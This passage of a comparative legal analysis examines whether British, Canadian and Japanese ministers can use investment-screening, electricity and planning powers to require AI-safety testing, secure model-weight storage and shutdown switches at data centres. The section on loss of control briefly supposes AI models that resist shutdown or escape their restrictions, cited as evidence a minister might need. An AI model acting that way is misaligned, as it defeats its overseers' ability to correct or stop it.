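LetterOne also argued that the minister should have considered milder powers in other statutes. One of them, section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, lets ministers order telecoms companies to take steps in the interests of national security. Although that wording is broad, Farbey read it in the context of an act about investigatory powers and held that it had nothing to do with the risks of ownership. So courts look for a narrower purpose in security statutes too. She also held that a court had little or no scope to examine the choice between security powers.

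Even if a court will not ask whether the minister should have used a different act, it can still ask whether he used this one for its proper purpose. If an email showed that he had called in a data centre to help a British competitor, his expertise in security would not stop the court from quashing the order.

But the company might never see the email, because the government can ask for part of a security case to be heard in closed session, without the claimant or its lawyers. Special advocates, who are lawyers with access to the secret evidence, represent the claimant's interests there. LetterOne received only summaries of the main assessments. Mr Justice Swift gave two earlier disclosure rulings, neither of them about improper purpose. In one, he criticised the government for presenting summaries as if they were the original documents. In the other, he refused to order the disclosure of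 communications with the National Cyber Security Centre.

LetterOne appealed only on compensation. It argued that buyers had offered less because they knew it had to sell, and that paying it fair market value would not have harmed national security. Lord Justice Singh (2025), in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor*, was prepared to assume that the order to sell had deprived LetterOne of its property. In such cases, human rights law normally requires that the owner receive an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but not always full compensation. LetterOne had chosen the buyer, subject to security checks, and kept the proceeds. Parliament had also left compensation out of the scheme, while allowing ministers to give financial help. The other two judges agreed, and the court dismissed the appeal in November 2025.

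The ruling strengthens the government's position in negotiations, because an AI company that could be forced to sell at a loss, without compensation, has good reason to accept conditions before a sale is ordered. But a minister who threatened a sale only to obtain promises unrelated to security would face the same objection as the councils that pressured Shell and the Leicester rugby club.

### Which AI risks would count

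If the company with the 300 megawatt data centre were buying the site and the minister called in the purchase, he would need different evidence for each danger. Each danger would also have to arise from the acquisition.

The theft of model weights by a hostile state is the easiest case. It resembles the theft of Upp's customer data, and the conditions rejected in Upp included security audits and limits on access. The minister would want an intelligence assessment that a hostile state was seeking such models, and technical advice on how it might get into this site and why the proposed safeguards would help. If the buyer's owners were open to pressure from that state, the link with the acquisition would be obvious.

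The link is less obvious if the buyer is a Californian company with careless security. The company could argue that thieves would pursue its weights wherever it kept them, so the risk does not come from buying land in Britain. The minister could reply that the purchase will bring the weights into a building he has to protect. Given the latitude the court allowed in *LetterOne*, a court would probably accept the minister's argument if officials had explained it properly at the time. Secure storage, requirement (b), therefore has a much firmer basis in investment screening than in planning or electricity law.

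AI-assisted attacks also seem to be a national security matter. A model that could help someone disable the power network or make a biological weapon would clearly be more than a consumer problem. The minister would need test results, from this model or a similar one, showing that it gave attackers real help, and an explanation of who could gain access to it. He would also have to show that requirement (a) reduced the danger. Testing only shows what a model can do, so the order should say what happens after a bad result, such as tighter access or a delayed release.

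The company's best reply would be that it could train the same model in Texas and sell access to it in Britain. The condition might then reduce the risk only a little, and the minister would have trouble showing that the risk arose from the acquisition. The minister would have a better argument if the site gave the company computing power it could not easily get elsewhere.

Unfair hiring decisions and bad financial advice may harm a great many people, but more evidence of that harm would not turn it into a threat to national security. Large-scale interference in elections might qualify, since Callanan accepted that a threat to democracy could amount to a security risk. General caution about AI would not justify intervention either, because the minister must be satisfied that a risk probably exists, and "we do not know what this model can do" does not yet describe a risk.

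The difficult case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The government would point out that the act does not mention hostile states, and that Lord Hoffmann's definition covers the security of the people as well as the state. A system that shut down hospitals would do the same damage whether or not a foreign government had told it to. Callanan called security risks "multifaceted and constantly evolving".

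The company would reply that ministers presented the bill as protection against hostile buyers. An accident with a dangerous machine, however severe, is a matter of public safety, which the government declined to include. The danger would be the same if a loyal British company owned the machine, which suggests that it comes from the technology and not from the acquisition.

The company's second point seems stronger than the first. A severe enough loss of control could threaten national security on any sensible definition, and a court would be reluctant to reject the security agencies' advice that it could. But the minister would still have to connect the risk to this purchase. He would need tests in which similar models had resisted shutdown or escaped their restrictions, a credible account of how that could lead to harm on a national scale, and evidence that the new owner would run such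 models at the site. He would be wise to get that assessment from the security agencies as well as the AI Security Institute.

Requirement (c), an emergency shutdown, is easier to defend if the minister can also give a more conventional reason for it, such as the risk that a hostile state would take over the site's computers and use them for an attack. A switch that software could not block would help against that too.

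### When nobody acquires anything

The act would not cover every data centre, even if a court read national security broadly. A company that builds on land it already owns may not acquire anything relevant. Planning permission and a grid connection do not by themselves transfer control of a company or an asset. Training a model does not look like an acquisition either, because the developer creates the weights rather than obtaining them from someone else.

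New projects often involve some acquisition. The company may buy or lease the site, and land is a qualifying asset. An outside investor may take a large stake in the subsidiary that will run the site. Even a purchase of chips could count as "tangible moveable property". In the April 2021 debate recorded by Hansard, however, Lord Lansley understood ministers to mean that they would rarely use the act for individual assets. A minister who called in an order of chips in order to regulate the AI model would also face the argument that the acquisition was only a pretext.

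These powers are harder to use against existing operators. If an investor bought a data centre seven years ago, it is too late for an ordinary call-in. If the minister knew about a purchase two years ago and did nothing, the six-month limit for calling it in has passed. He also cannot call in the same acquisition a second time just because the operator has since started to train much more dangerous models. He can vary a final order he has already made, but he makes no such order when he clears a deal.

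This gives ministers a reason to impose conditions early, while they still can. Officials in the Upp case advised that there would be no second chance, and the court did not object. The conditions must still be necessary and proportionate. A minister who imposed strict testing on a small site only because its owner might one day train a powerful model would have a weaker case than one who had seen the company's plans.

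Canada's investment-screening law also depends on an investment, so the problem is not peculiar to Britain.

### Adding a public-interest ground

Ministers can also intervene in certain mergers on public-interest grounds under the Enterprise Act 2002, while the competition authority normally deals with the rest. National security was one of these grounds until the 2021 act replaced that part of the regime, as TLT's *One year in* notes. The remaining grounds concern the media, financial stability and public health emergencies.

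The 2002 act lets ministers add a ground for intervening in a takeover by order, with Parliament's approval. They did so in 2008, during the banking crisis, so that they could consider financial stability when reviewing Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS. The minister had intervened in that takeover about five weeks before the order. In 2020 ministers added another ground, the ability to deal with public health emergencies.

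Ministers could try to add "the safe development of advanced AI" in the same way. An improper-purpose challenge to the order would be difficult, because the power exists to let ministers identify new public interests in mergers, and preventing serious harm from AI is plainly a public interest. The order would also avoid the argument about whether loss of control is a security or a safety matter. It would take far less time than a new act, and both Houses would have a chance to reject it.

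But this route covers only mergers, in which two businesses come together. The deal must normally also meet a threshold based on turnover or market share, so buying an empty field would not qualify. The minister would have to show that the merger itself might harm the public interest, and aim any conditions at that harm. He might have a good case if one AI developer bought another and planned to close its safety team, but he would have very little basis for intervening if a pension fund bought a data centre and didn't change how it ran.

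## Canada: reasonableness review and the British Columbia electricity case

Canadian law, like British law, forbids a public authority to use a power for an improper purpose. The main difference is that a British judge decides the statutory purpose and holds the minister to it, while a Canadian judge usually applies reasonableness review, asking whether the minister's own reading of the power was reasonable, even if the judge would have read it more narrowly. In 2025 British Columbia's appeal court took this approach to a cabinet order that kept cryptocurrency mines off the electricity grid. This is probably the decided case most similar to one about AI data centres.

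### From a liquor licence to a boycott

Frank Roncarelli, a Jehovah's Witness, owned a restaurant in Montreal. In the 1940s the Quebec police were arresting Witnesses for handing out religious literature without a licence, and Roncarelli put up bail for several hundred of them. In December 1946 Maurice Duplessis, Quebec's premier and attorney general, told the manager of the province's Liquor Commission to cancel the restaurant's liquor licence. The statute let the commission cancel licences at its discretion. Roncarelli sued Duplessis for damages, and in 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada found for him by six to three and added $25,000 to the trial judge's award.

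Mullan's *The Role of the Judiciary in the Review of Administrative Policy Decisions* opens with the best-known passage from *Roncarelli v Duplessis*, in which Justice Rand wrote that every statute has a perspective within which the legislature means it to operate, and that departing from it is "just as objectionable as fraud or corruption". The liquor statute dealt with selling liquor, which has nothing to do with posting bail. Justice Cartwright, dissenting, thought the legislature had left the commission free to decide as it saw fit. *The Legacy of Roncarelli v. Duplessis*, in the McGill Law Journal, describes Rand's opinion as the one that left a profound mark on Canadian public law.

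Mullan notes that nobody knows whether Duplessis had a policy against all licensees who bailed out Witnesses or only wanted to punish this one. The difference may not matter, because the statute's limits apply either way. A government that cut off every developer with untested models would face the same objection as one that cut off a single critic, though a court would view the first much more favourably.

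A minister can act for an improper purpose without spite, by pursuing a legitimate policy under the wrong statute. In *Re Multi-Malls* (1976), a developer needed a permit to connect a shopping centre to a highway, and the transport minister refused because the shopping centre conflicted with the government's planning policy. The Ontario Court of Appeal held that the highway statute gave him the permit power for purposes such as safe traffic, and that he could not use it to control land use. An energy minister who refused a grid connection because colleagues distrusted the applicant's AI models would be in much the same position.

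Alberta's cabinet made a similar mistake at about the same time. It used an environmental statute to restrict development on a strip about half a mile wide around Edmonton. An official then wrote to the landowners that the strip was for a transport and utility corridor. Heppner, one of the landowners, challenged the restriction and won because the statute did not let the cabinet reserve land for roads and power lines.

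In *Shell Canada Products Limited v. City of Vancouver* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four against a council that had resolved to stop buying from Shell until the group left South Africa. Justice Sopinka, for the majority, held that a council may act only for municipal purposes. Vancouver's council was trying to change what a company did on another continent, and the majority saw no benefit to the city's residents in their capacity as residents.

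Justice McLachlin wrote a strong dissent. She thought judges should be slow to overrule elected councillors on what is good for their city, and that a community's welfare includes its moral convictions as well as its drains and roads. Vancouver was also only choosing a supplier, and any other customer may refuse to deal with a firm whose conduct it dislikes.

Later courts have moved towards her view of municipal powers. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *114957 Canada ltée (Spraytech, Société d'arrosage) et al. v. Hudson (Town)* (2001), lawn-care companies challenged a Quebec town's ban on most pesticide use. The court upheld the ban under a general power to protect residents' welfare, and the majority quoted McLachlin's dissent with approval. But bylaws must still have a proper municipal purpose. BLG's *Municipal Bylaws Can Still be Challenged* (2013), a law firm's commentary, discusses a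 2012 case in which the judge held that Toronto's ban on shark fins lacked one.

Pesticides can drift into neighbouring gardens, so restricting them protects local residents, whereas Toronto's shark fin ban concerned harm to sharks far from the city. Requiring a data centre to have a power cut-off for firefighters would be closer to the pesticide case. If a city instead required tests of a model with customers all over the world, the rule would be closer to the shark fin ban, unless the city could show a danger to its own residents.

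### Vavilov and the reasonable reading

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies who were living as Canadians under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for children of a foreign government's employees. In 2019 the Supreme Court used his case to rewrite the rules of judicial review. Under *Vavilov*, courts presume that reasonableness is the standard for reviewing a decision, including the decision-maker's view of the limits of its own power.

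Courts depart from reasonableness review when the legislature tells them to apply a stricter standard. They also use "correctness" review, in which judges decide the question for themselves, for constitutional questions, general legal questions of central importance to the whole legal system, and questions about the boundaries between administrative bodies. Correctness review is close to the normal British approach to questions of law.

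To be reasonable, a decision must rest on coherent reasoning that fits the facts and the law. The statute's words, context and purpose still limit how a minister can plausibly interpret it, and sometimes they allow only one interpretation. Vavilov himself won because the registrar had read the exception without considering the surrounding words, which suggested that it covered people with diplomatic immunity, and his parents had none.

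A British court interpreting the hypothetical connection clause would have to choose between the narrow reading (keeping the grid stable) and the broad one (protecting the public). A Canadian court could accept both readings as reasonable, in which case the minister's choice would stand. But if the rest of the act were about voltage and cables, the court could still hold that no reasonable minister would read the clause as covering biological weapons.

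### What happened to "completely unrelated"

*Vavilov* left some doubt about how courts should review delegated legislation, because an older and more lenient test seemed to apply. In *Katz*, a 2013 case about Ontario's attempt to control prescription drug prices, the Supreme Court had said that regulations conflicted with a statute's purpose only if they were "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to it. Justice Abella thought it would take an egregious case to strike regulations down on that ground.

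The Supreme Court of Canada dropped this threshold in *Auer v. Auer* (2024). Roland Auer, a divorced father, argued that the federal cabinet had exceeded its powers when it made the guidelines for calculating child support. The Divorce Act required the cabinet to base them on the principle that both parents must support their children according to their "relative abilities to contribute". Auer said the guidelines did not follow this principle because, among other things, they ignored the other parent's income and the state benefits she received.

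Justice Côté, writing for all nine judges, held that *Katz* had given ministers too much room to enlarge their own powers. Regulations must now fall within a reasonable interpretation of the enabling statute, whoever made them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada lowers the bar for striking down unreasonable regulations* describes the old test as "hyper-deferential". Auer still lost, because the act gave the cabinet extremely broad authority over child support, and the obligation parents share need not be shared equally or measured in a particular way.

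The rest of *Katz* remains law, and most of it favours governments. The challenger must show that a regulation is invalid. Where possible, the court interprets the regulation so that it fits its enabling act. The court reads both broadly, with their purposes in mind, and does not ask whether the policy is wise or will work.

*Auer* is less clear about motive. Côté repeated a warning that judges should not examine the "political, economic, social or partisan considerations" behind a regulation. She also accepted that the record may reveal an improper motive, as it did in *Roncarelli*. These statements are consistent if the court mainly compares the regulation with its enabling act and uses the record to understand the connection between them. Federal regulations usually come with a published statement of their reasons and expected effects, which helps the court understand that connection.

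This makes a Canadian case about regulations rather different from *Halls*, in which the English Court of Appeal refused to let a council rely on a lawful purpose it might have had. In Canada, an incriminating email from AI officials might matter less to the result if the act could reasonably support the shutdown switch anyway. The company might also have more trouble getting the email. Mullan noted in 1999 that federal law let the government certify documents as cabinet confidences, and that courts could not look behind the certificate.

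### The order against cryptocurrency mines

The British Columbia litigation concerned Conifex, a timber company that wanted to diversify into high-performance computing. It planned to start with cryptocurrency mining, in which computers solve mathematical problems to validate transactions and earn new currency, and later offer the same facilities to AI developers. In April 2022 it asked BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility that supplies about 95 per cent of the province's electricity, to connect sites at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek. Each would draw up to 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW, the same as the hypothetical AI data centre.

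BC Hydro was receiving an unprecedented number of such requests. Its 2021 plan forecast a surplus of electricity until about 2031, but it had gathered the data before the rush. One executive estimated that all the requests from cryptocurrency mines would take 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes, while the utility served 2 million. Quebec and Manitoba had already suspended similar connections.

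On 21 December 2022 the provincial cabinet (formally the Lieutenant Governor in Council) made an order under section 3 of the Utilities Commission Act. It directed the Utilities Commission, the independent regulator, to release BC Hydro for 18 months from its duty to serve new cryptocurrency mines. The order named four large projects, including both of Conifex's. The commission complied a week later, and BC Hydro removed Conifex's two sites from the connection queue.

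In *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary freeze on cryptocurrency interconnections*, a note on the trial judgment, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says that the province has used cabinet directions of this kind fairly often and that they have sometimes been controversial.

Conifex lost at trial in February 2024 and appealed. By the time the appeal was heard, the pause had expired and the legislature had given the cabinet an express power over electricity for cryptocurrency. (Later statutes deal with data centres more generally.) Conifex had decided to serve AI customers instead. The government argued that the appeal was moot, but the judges disagreed because a ruling that the order was unlawful might help Conifex recover its places in the queue.

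Justice Riley wrote the unanimous judgment, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025). Section 3 lets the cabinet direct the commission to use any power the commission has, and the commission must obey "despite" most other provisions of the act. Conifex made three arguments against the order:

1. *Discrimination.* The act forbids a utility to discriminate unduly between customers. The commission had no power to deny service because of what a customer did with the electricity, so the cabinet could not order it to do so.
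2. *The purpose of the act.* A utility receives a monopoly and in return must serve everybody fairly, an arrangement that lawyers call the regulatory compact. Conifex said that the order contradicted this central purpose.
3. *The missing hearing.* The commission can release a utility from its duty to serve only after a hearing, and it had not held one.

The third argument failed quickly. The commission had to obey the cabinet despite the provision about hearings, and Riley thought it would be absurd to hold one when the result was already fixed.

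### The cost-of-service finding

Riley first looked at how the commission and earlier courts had used the term "discrimination". In 2017 the commission had refused to approve cheaper electricity for poor households, because poverty is a personal characteristic and not a way of consuming electricity. In 2015 it had approved a special rate for ships that plug in while in port, because those customers use power in an unusual way. A 1972 judgment had stopped BC Hydro from demanding deposits from customers who seemed unlikely to pay. Riley concluded from these decisions that the cabinet could reasonably read the act as allowing different treatment for a group whose electricity use had distinctive effects on costs or supply.

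Cryptocurrency mines were easy to put in such a group because of their electricity use. Their computers run almost all the time. Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site and almost half the expected output of Site C, a dam that was costing some $16 billion.

Conifex replied, fairly persuasively, that the mines would impose no cost on anyone else, because under the approved tariffs new industrial customers pay for their own connections and BC Hydro need not connect them until it is able to. Riley answered that this assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. If the mines went ahead, BC Hydro might have to build or buy more generation than it had planned, and everybody's rates could rise.

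Conifex said that it could switch both sites from cryptocurrency to AI without changing its connection requests. If the problem was the size and steadiness of the load, it is hard to see why the order applied to cryptocurrency and not to AI. The court did not need to resolve this point, but the government could answer that most of the sudden demand came from cryptocurrency, and that it is allowed to deal with one problem at a time.

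### The wider holding

Riley gave a second, broader reason for upholding the order. Even if the order did discriminate unduly, the cabinet was not bound by all the considerations that bind the commission. The commission is an expert regulator, while the cabinet sets energy policy. He said at paragraph 110 that the cabinet could make such an order for "any number of policy reasons", provided it did not contradict the act's broader objectives.

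He described those objectives broadly. "At the highest level", a cabinet could reasonably think that the act exists to meet the public's present and future energy needs in a way that is safe, reliable, just and consistent with the government's policy on conserving, producing and consuming energy. The regulatory compact was an important part of that purpose, but not all of it.

Reasonableness review helped the government here. Riley had to find only that the cabinet could reasonably adopt this description of the act, not that it was the best one. The description is arguably partly circular, because a government that must act consistently with its own energy policy sets some of its own limits, but that policy still has to be about energy.

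The trial judge had accepted an 18-month pause while the government studied the problem, but thought a complete moratorium would need legislation. The appeal court noted this opinion without ruling on it.

### Water, smells and untested AI

One of the older cases Conifex cited was *St. Lawrence Rendering v Cornwall* (1951). A rendering plant, which boils down animal remains for fat, was producing foul smells in an Ontario town. The town passed by-laws to cut off the plant's water. An Ontario court struck them down because the public utilities statute allowed the town to cut off water only for unpaid bills.

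The problem was the plant's smell, not its use of water, though the neighbours' complaints may have been justified. *Conifex* differs because British Columbia had evidence that the mines' electricity consumption affected other customers, and because the provincial cabinet had a far wider power than the town did.

Suppose the cabinet made the same order about AI systems that had not been independently tested, instead of cryptocurrency. BC Hydro would no longer have to connect a data centre unless outside experts had tested the models trained or run there.

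The cost-of-service holding would not support this order, because the order would treat a company differently once its model passed the test, even though the model would use as much electricity as before. The cabinet could pause all very large AI data centres because of their demand for power, and *Conifex* would strongly support that. But companies would then have no reason to test their models, since testing would not get them connected.

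The wider holding is more useful to the government, at least if read literally. Preventing harm from AI is a policy reason, and testing a model does not contradict the aim of supplying people with safe and reliable electricity. The cabinet would also be directing the commission to use a power it undoubtedly has.

But the literal reading of paragraph 110 cannot be quite right. It would allow anything that did not actively contradict the act's objectives, even a requirement unrelated to them, such as that data-centre owners learn French. That would be more lenient than the old *Katz* test, which let a court strike down regulations completely unrelated to the statutory purpose, and *Auer* abandoned that test because it was too lenient towards governments. Riley was bound by *Auer* and relied on it throughout, and elsewhere in the judgment he wrote of "matters of energy policy". A later court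 would probably read the holding in light of both.

The government's best response would be to present the order as energy policy, using the same scarcity argument that could support the British Data Centre Covenant. If a cabinet may prefer a smelter to a cryptocurrency mine, it might also prefer AI developers that can show their models are reasonably safe. Riley's description of the act includes the government's objectives for consumption, and nothing in the judgment requires a cabinet to ignore what consumers do with the electricity.

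This argument has a real chance of succeeding, and a better one than any comparable argument under the British Electricity Act. It would be most convincing if the province had too little electricity for all the applicants and ranked them by several public benefits, with testing as one factor. It would be weak if there were plenty of power and the cabinet refused only untested AI, because the cabinet would then appear to be regulating AI rather than allocating electricity. The trial judge's doubts about a moratorium would also weigh against an order with no end date.

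Much as in Britain, the other AI-safety requirements would rest on different arguments. An order pausing service to sites without a safe emergency shutdown could rely on the cost-of-service reasoning, provided the shutdown protected the grid. Secure storage of model weights has no effect on electricity consumption, so a requirement for it would depend on the same allocation argument as testing.

### Ottawa and the provinces

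A Canadian government can interpret its statute reasonably and still lose in court, because the constitution divides lawmaking between the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures. A provincial act cannot give ministers a power that the province does not have. Provinces control municipalities, most business activity within their borders and the management of electricity generation. The federal Parliament controls defence, criminal law and international trade, and can legislate on some matters of national concern.

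The Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Auer* that judges review this question for correctness, so they do not defer to the province's view merely because it is reasonable. They identify the law's main purpose and effects, which Canadian lawyers call its "pith and substance", and then decide which level of government may deal with that subject.

Two cases from Montreal show how much can depend on the way a court describes a law. In 1955 the Supreme Court struck down a Quebec law that let cities close shops on certain Catholic feast days. The judges thought the law was really about religious observance, although it was written as a rule about shops, and they treated religious observance as a matter for federal criminal law. In 1978 the court voted six to three to uphold Montreal's power to restrict assemblies and parades. The majority saw this as a local measure to prevent disorder, not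 an attempt to create a crime.

A province could require a shutdown switch to protect its grid with little risk of breaching this limit. Requiring tests for biological-weapons skills would be riskier, especially if ministers announced that they were defending Canada. The company would argue that the electricity order was really a national security or criminal law measure. The province could reply that it routinely regulates dangerous businesses, and that a model trained in British Columbia can hurt people there. That reply is plausible because Canadian courts often accept that a subject has both federal and provincial aspects, but the province's case would be stronger if it relied on local harms.

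The provinces hold the powers over land and electricity, while Ottawa has the clearest authority over the gravest dangers from AI. Ottawa cannot easily fix this mismatch by taking over the provincial powers. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that much of the federal Impact Assessment Act was unconstitutional, partly because it let federal ministers stop projects for reasons that went beyond federal responsibilities. Ministers deciding whether a data centre's effect on fisheries was acceptable could not use that decision to rule on the data centre's overall merits.

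### Orders under the Investment Canada Act

Foreign investment is a federal matter, and the Investment Canada Act gives the federal government its most direct control over a foreign AI company. Ministers review investments that could injure national security and may refer them to the federal cabinet. In a case about the Canadian arm of the Chinese camera maker Hikvision, the Federal Court said the cabinet may then take "any measures that it considers advisable to protect national security", including blocking the investment, attaching conditions or forcing the investor to sell. The investor cannot appeal but can seek judicial review.

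This wording is looser than Britain's, which requires a final order to be necessary and proportionate. "Considers advisable" leaves the choice of measure largely to the cabinet, and reasonableness review gives it more discretion still. The words "to protect national security" still limit the purpose. A cabinet could reasonably require secure storage of model weights if it feared theft by a foreign state, but it could not use the power to make an AI company's hiring software fairer.

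The Canadian act also covers some projects that the British one would miss, because it applies when a foreign investor establishes a new business in Canada as well as when it buys one. A foreign developer that built a data centre and set up a local company to run it could therefore face a review. But the Canadian act applies only to non-Canadians, unlike the British act, which also covers domestic buyers.

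TikTok Canada is an example of a business that a foreign owner created. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the company dated from 2020, promoted the video app to advertisers and creators, and belonged indirectly to the Chinese group ByteDance. On 6 November 2024 the government announced that it had ordered the company to wind up after a security review. The order closed the company's offices, but Canadians could go on using the app. A government that tries to control an AI model through the building that houses it may likewise leave the model in use.

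The government did not disclose its specific reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *Canadian Foreign Investment Law* reports that ByteDance went to the Federal Court in December 2024, arguing that the decision was unreasonable and the procedure unfair. The company said that officials had not engaged with it properly, had given it no guidance on possible remedies and had not responded to the undertakings it offered.

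The court never ruled on those arguments. In January 2026 Justice Zinn set the order aside and sent the matter back to the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, in a short judgment that gave no reasons (BetaKit, *Court allows TikTok to continue operating in Canada, for now*). Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, pointed out that the government itself had asked for the order to be set aside as part of what was in effect a settlement, not a win for TikTok as some early reports had suggested. The case therefore gives almost no guidance on how far the cabinet's power extends.

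Joly finished the new review on 9 March 2026 and let the investment proceed. The Government of Canada's *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026) describes legally binding undertakings by TikTok to control access to Canadians' data through security gateways, protect minors better, and let an independent monitor audit its data controls. TikTok also committed to keeping its presence in Canada and investing in the country's cultural sector.

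Most of this could serve as a model for AI. A developer could promise to keep its weights behind similar controls, and a monitor could check them continuously. (British officials had rejected a package with regular independent audits in the Upp case, so governments disagree on how far to rely on such promises.) The same document could require independent tests of whether models can help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and the security agencies could explain why the tests are needed.

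The promises about children and culture are harder to connect with national security, though the government might rely on the act's other aims, including jobs and economic growth, for some of the package. TikTok agreed to the terms and had no reason to challenge them, so nobody has had to argue the point. An AI company that wanted to open quickly might likewise promise more than the cabinet could lawfully demand. If it refused to make such promises and the cabinet blocked the investment for that reason alone, its lawyers would cite *Roncarelli* first.

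The Investment Canada Act's review powers would not apply to a Canadian owner, so Conifex could build its 300 MW project in British Columbia without review under the Act. A foreign developer that only rented computing time there would probably not be making an investment under the Act.

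## Japan: abuse of discretion and informal pressure

Japanese courts, like British and Canadian ones, can overturn a decision because the authority used its power for an improper purpose, which they treat as one kind of abuse of discretion. Otherwise, they allow officials considerable discretion. Officials also rely heavily on administrative guidance, a request that the recipient can legally refuse. A government that wanted AI-safety testing would probably begin by asking for it, so it matters what officials may do while they wait for an answer.

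### Exceeding or abusing discretion

Article 30 of the *Administrative Case Litigation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 1962) allows a court to revoke a discretionary decision only if the authority exceeded or abused its discretion. The act does not define abuse, so judges have developed the categories. Ishizaki's university lecture notes, *2013年度行政法レジュメ（10）* (2013), list factual mistakes, unequal treatment, disproportionate penalties, betrayal of legitimate trust, and failure to consider something important. They also list improper purposes and irrelevant considerations under a single heading.

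The best-known ruling on officials' discretion concerned McLean, an American who came to Japan in 1969 to teach English at a Berlitz school. He left the school after 17 days for another teaching job without telling the immigration authorities, and he joined peaceful protests against the Vietnam War. When he asked to stay for another year, the justice minister refused, mainly because of the protests. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1978. The court held that the minister's decision would be unlawful only if it had no factual basis at all or was clearly and grossly unreasonable by the ordinary standards of society. The judgment appears in *裁量の審査に関する最高裁判所の裁判例*, a collection of Supreme Court rulings on discretion.

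The judges accepted that the constitution protected McLean's protests, but held that the minister could still count them against him. An English court that followed the Leicester rugby case would find that hard to accept. The judges did, however, identify the purposes of immigration control, including public order, public health and a stable labour market. They also said that the purpose and breadth of discretion vary between kinds of decision, so a building inspector cannot claim as much discretion as an immigration minister.

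Courts are also cautious about technical questions. In the Ikata case, residents challenged the government's permit for a nuclear reactor, and in 1992 they lost in the Supreme Court. The judges asked whether the government's safety standards were unreasonable in light of current science, and whether its expert advisers had made serious errors or omissions in applying them. They did not decide for themselves whether the reactor was safe. The residents formally had to prove their case, but the government held all the safety documents, so it first had to show how it had reached its decision. If it did not, the court would presume the decision was unreasonable.

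*Ikata* gives officials latitude in judging a danger that the legislature has told them to judge. The reactor statute in that case required the government to prevent nuclear disasters and to consult an expert commission. The ruling does not help a building inspector who refuses an AI data centre on safety grounds but has no statutory task concerning AI models. Hiring excellent experts would not change this, nor would the fact that judges know even less about neural networks than about reactors.

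### Reviewing how officials reached a decision

Since the 1990s the Supreme Court has looked more closely at officials' reasoning. In 1996 it ruled for a Jehovah's Witness at a technical college in Kobe who had refused on religious grounds to practise kendo, a martial art. He did well in his other subjects and offered to write reports instead. The college would not consider this, made him repeat a year twice and then expelled him. The court held that the college had failed to consider an alternative that other colleges already used.

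A 2007 case came closer to improper purpose. A quarrying company wanted to build a pier on a public shore in Kagoshima to ship out its rock. The official in charge refused permission and kept urging the company to build the pier in a harbour about 600 metres from the quarry, although building there was hardly feasible. Nothing suggested that the company's plan would do much harm to the environment or traffic. The court found the refusal unlawful because the official had considered irrelevant factors and failed to consider relevant ones.

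The judges still used the old formula about gross unreasonableness, but Ishizaki sees a change in their approach. The challenger must still normally prove the abuse of discretion, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2006 case about a teachers' union that wanted to hold a meeting in a school.

Under this kind of review, a court could find a decision unlawful even if AI safety was only a secondary purpose. If an electricity official accepted a shutdown system that was worse for the grid in order to promote AI safety, the company could argue, without having to prove that AI safety was the main purpose, that the official had given weight to something outside the statute and so reached an unreasonable result.

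### The playground and the bathhouse

The leading cases on improper purpose come from a small town in Yamagata, in northern Japan. In 1968 a businessman was planning a bathhouse with private rooms where women would attend to male customers, in practice a sex business. The law banned such places within 200 metres of certain public facilities, including schools and approved children's facilities. He had checked and found none that close to his site, since the local school had closed. When he told the mayor about his plans in April, the mayor said the bathhouse would be good for the town's development.

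Residents and women's groups disagreed, and the mayor changed his mind. The town asked the prefecture, the regional government, to ban such bathhouses there, but the prefectural assembly could not change the rules quickly enough. In mid-May the police noticed a playground on part of the old school's land. It did not yet legally count as a children's facility because nobody had asked the prefecture to approve it.

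On 25 May a senior prefectural official told an assembly committee that upgrading the playground was the only remaining way to stop the bathhouse. Two days later the town council passed its first playground ordinance. Residents donated play equipment and a sandpit. The town applied for approval on 4 June, and the governor granted it on 10 June. The playground was 134.5 metres from the bathhouse.

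The company opened anyway. The authorities closed the business for 60 days, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. Two courts convicted the company, but the Sendai High Court ruled in its favour in a separate damages case. The Supreme Court then decided both cases within a month of each other.

On 26 May 1978 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the governor's approval was a marked abuse of power and upheld the award of damages. The company received 100,000 yen, all it had asked for, although the High Court put its lost profits at about 800,000 yen. On 16 June the Supreme Court of Japan (1978) acquitted the company. It reasoned that playgrounds exist to give children healthy recreation and that approvals should serve that aim. The judges found that the main motive for this approval was to stop the bathhouse, and that there was no other need or urgency to upgrade the playground. The approval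 therefore could not make the company's business illegal.

The test is somewhat similar to the English dominant-purpose test. The lack of any independent need for the playground also brings to mind the question of whether the authority would have made the same decision anyway.

The High Court acknowledged that the playground met the official standards, and children could have used it. The abuse lay in using the approval against the company. The High Court called the approval void in relation to the bathhouse, so the town could keep its playground. An authority therefore cannot save its decision just by showing that it satisfied every formal condition.

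The legislature had chosen where to allow sex businesses, and this one satisfied the rules until officials arranged for a playground nearby. The prefecture still had a sympathetic case, since many people would think such a business should not open near a playground. It was also about to ban new ones in the town through an ordinance it expected to bring into force in early August, so officials were using the playground to avoid a wait of about two months.

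In an AI version, a town might hear of the 300 megawatt data centre and then give a nearby field a protected status that rules out large electrical equipment. If the minutes showed that the town wanted to keep out untested models, and nobody had previously thought the field needed protection, the case would closely resemble Yamagata. The company's challenge would be much harder if the town had already planned the protection for flood control and merely welcomed the effect on AI.

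The rulings leave some room for mixed purposes. A shutdown condition that an electricity official imposed mainly to protect the grid would probably survive review if engineers could show an independent need for it. The Supreme Court did not have to decide how much a weaker improper motive matters, because the officials in Yamagata had been open about their motive.

### Administrative guidance

The bathhouse case also involved administrative guidance. Before the company could get its licence as an ordinary public bath, officials pressed it to promise in writing that it would not offer the services they objected to. The company signed the promise and then broke it. The breach did not help the prefecture in court, because the order closing the business was based on the playground, not the promise.

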